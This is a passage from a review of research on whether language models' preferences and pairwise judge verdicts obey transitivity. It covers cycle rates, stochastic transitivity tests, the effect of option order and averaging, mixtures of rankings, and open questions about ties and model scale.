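The middle column shows the results of the test for weak stochastic transitivity. A set fails if even one of its 35 groups of three wrongs forms a cycle, so the 40% failure rate is not comparable with the cycle rates for judges. If each preference were decided by a coin toss, a set would pass only 0.24% of the time.

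Reversing the order of the two wrongs again had a large effect, changing the model's ranking or its pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. With one group of wrongs, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst in one order and second-least bad in the other.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, which hid most of this. Four of the five models then passed both tests, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on every set. The exception was Llama 4, whose averaged choices had violations in 11 of the 35 groups of three, slightly more than the nine or so expected from coin-tossing.

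These results are a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering*, which also averages over orders and wordings. An averaged ranking may not match any answer a user would actually get.

### Do conflicting criteria cause the cycles?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model has learned from people with incompatible values and contains several transitive rankings, which its answers mix. Such a model is like a chooser who draws one criterion at random, rather than a committee that votes.

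Seven open-weight models were asked to compare 50 items in every possible pair for each of four tasks. Two tasks involved judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a driverless car should sacrifice) and two had factual answers (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The wording and order varied, and the options had random labels.

The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A model that picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z only 70% of the time violates this without forming a cycle, so the violation rate is not a cycle rate. Some violations are cycles, however. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an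 old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

For every model and task, the violations were larger than a single ranking with uniform noise would produce, even with the wording and order held fixed. The excess, averaged over the models, was 6.3 percentage points for moral dilemmas, 4.1 for half-lives, 2.7 for jokes and 2.3 for city populations. Moral dilemmas had the largest excess, as expected if conflicting values were responsible. But half-lives came second, even though a question about half-lives has only one criterion, so difficulty may matter as much as conflict.

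Models can also be confused about particular facts. The distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 seems to mix rankings that put Denver third among the 50 cities with one that puts it 41st. Chawla and colleagues accept that such mixtures reflect confusion rather than plural values.

A mixture of rankings often predicted held-back choices better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But mixtures can't explain all the violations. The fitted mixture had only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, yet the excess was 3.3 points for Gemma and 7.7 points for OLMo, the largest on the half-lives task. The mixtures were also fitted to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so some of the "rankings" could be reactions to the wording or order of the prompt.

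Wasson and colleagues' mixture test suggests the opposite, since only 22% of their sets fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. But the test is strict, and a model with one ranking can fail it if it errs more often on some pairs than on others, like the person in Birnbaum's example who presses the wrong button. The same kind of noise can produce the violations Chawla and colleagues reported. Neither study can therefore establish whether a model counts criteria.

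*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. This training may have caused the violations by mixing the standards of many raters, but it also changes models in many other ways that could explain them.

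### Tests that are still missing

None of these studies arranged options in a rotated profile or tested whether a judge's cycles disappeared when it used a single criterion. Xu and colleagues came closest to the second test when they gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of questions for each instruction. The judge formed 23 cycles in 805 instructions both with and without the checklist. A checklist still contains several criteria, so this result is weak evidence of what a single criterion would do.

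These studies also don't compare how often a panel and its individual judges form cycles. Suppose three judges share one ranking and each independently makes mistakes in 20% of comparisons. Each judge alone forms a cycle in 16% of sets of three options, while their majority vote does so in about 9%. With a rotated profile (ABC, BCA, CAB) and no mistakes, only the panel would form cycles. If a panel formed cycles more often than its members, that would therefore be good evidence that their rankings conflict.

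The evidence on models declining to choose is just as limited. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses when it must answer "A" or "B", which can't show whether it lacks a preference. Chawla and colleagues say that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, but their analysis discards any reply that does not name one of the two options. Wasson and colleagues told Gemini to reply only with a number, and it sometimes gave words like "Both" or "Neither" a probability of at most 0.074%.

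When Xu and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo declare a tie after reasoning step by step, violations of transitivity rose from 47 to 92 of the 805 instructions. Ties create new ways to violate transitivity, so the increase doesn't mean that the judge formed more cycles. An experiment like Nielsen and Rigotti's, with separate answers for indifference and not knowing, would show whether a model's cycles come from pairs it cannot rank.

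### Larger and newer models

Larger and more capable models are usually more consistent when they choose between outcomes or tasks, as Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. each found across 20 or more models. In Chawla et al.'s data, Gemma 4 31B had smaller violations than the older Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B improved on Qwen 2.5 14B for jokes and cities, but its violations on the moral dilemmas were more than twice as large.

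For judges, the pattern is less clear. GPT-4o did better than the newer Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo formed about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo for reasons that had little to do with quality. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't always help either. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned step by step, it became less sensitive to the order of the answers, but its cycles rose from 23 to 47 of the 805 instructions. It is an open question whether this holds for models trained to reason. Wasson and colleagues' results can't settle it because they come from models that answered without reasoning.
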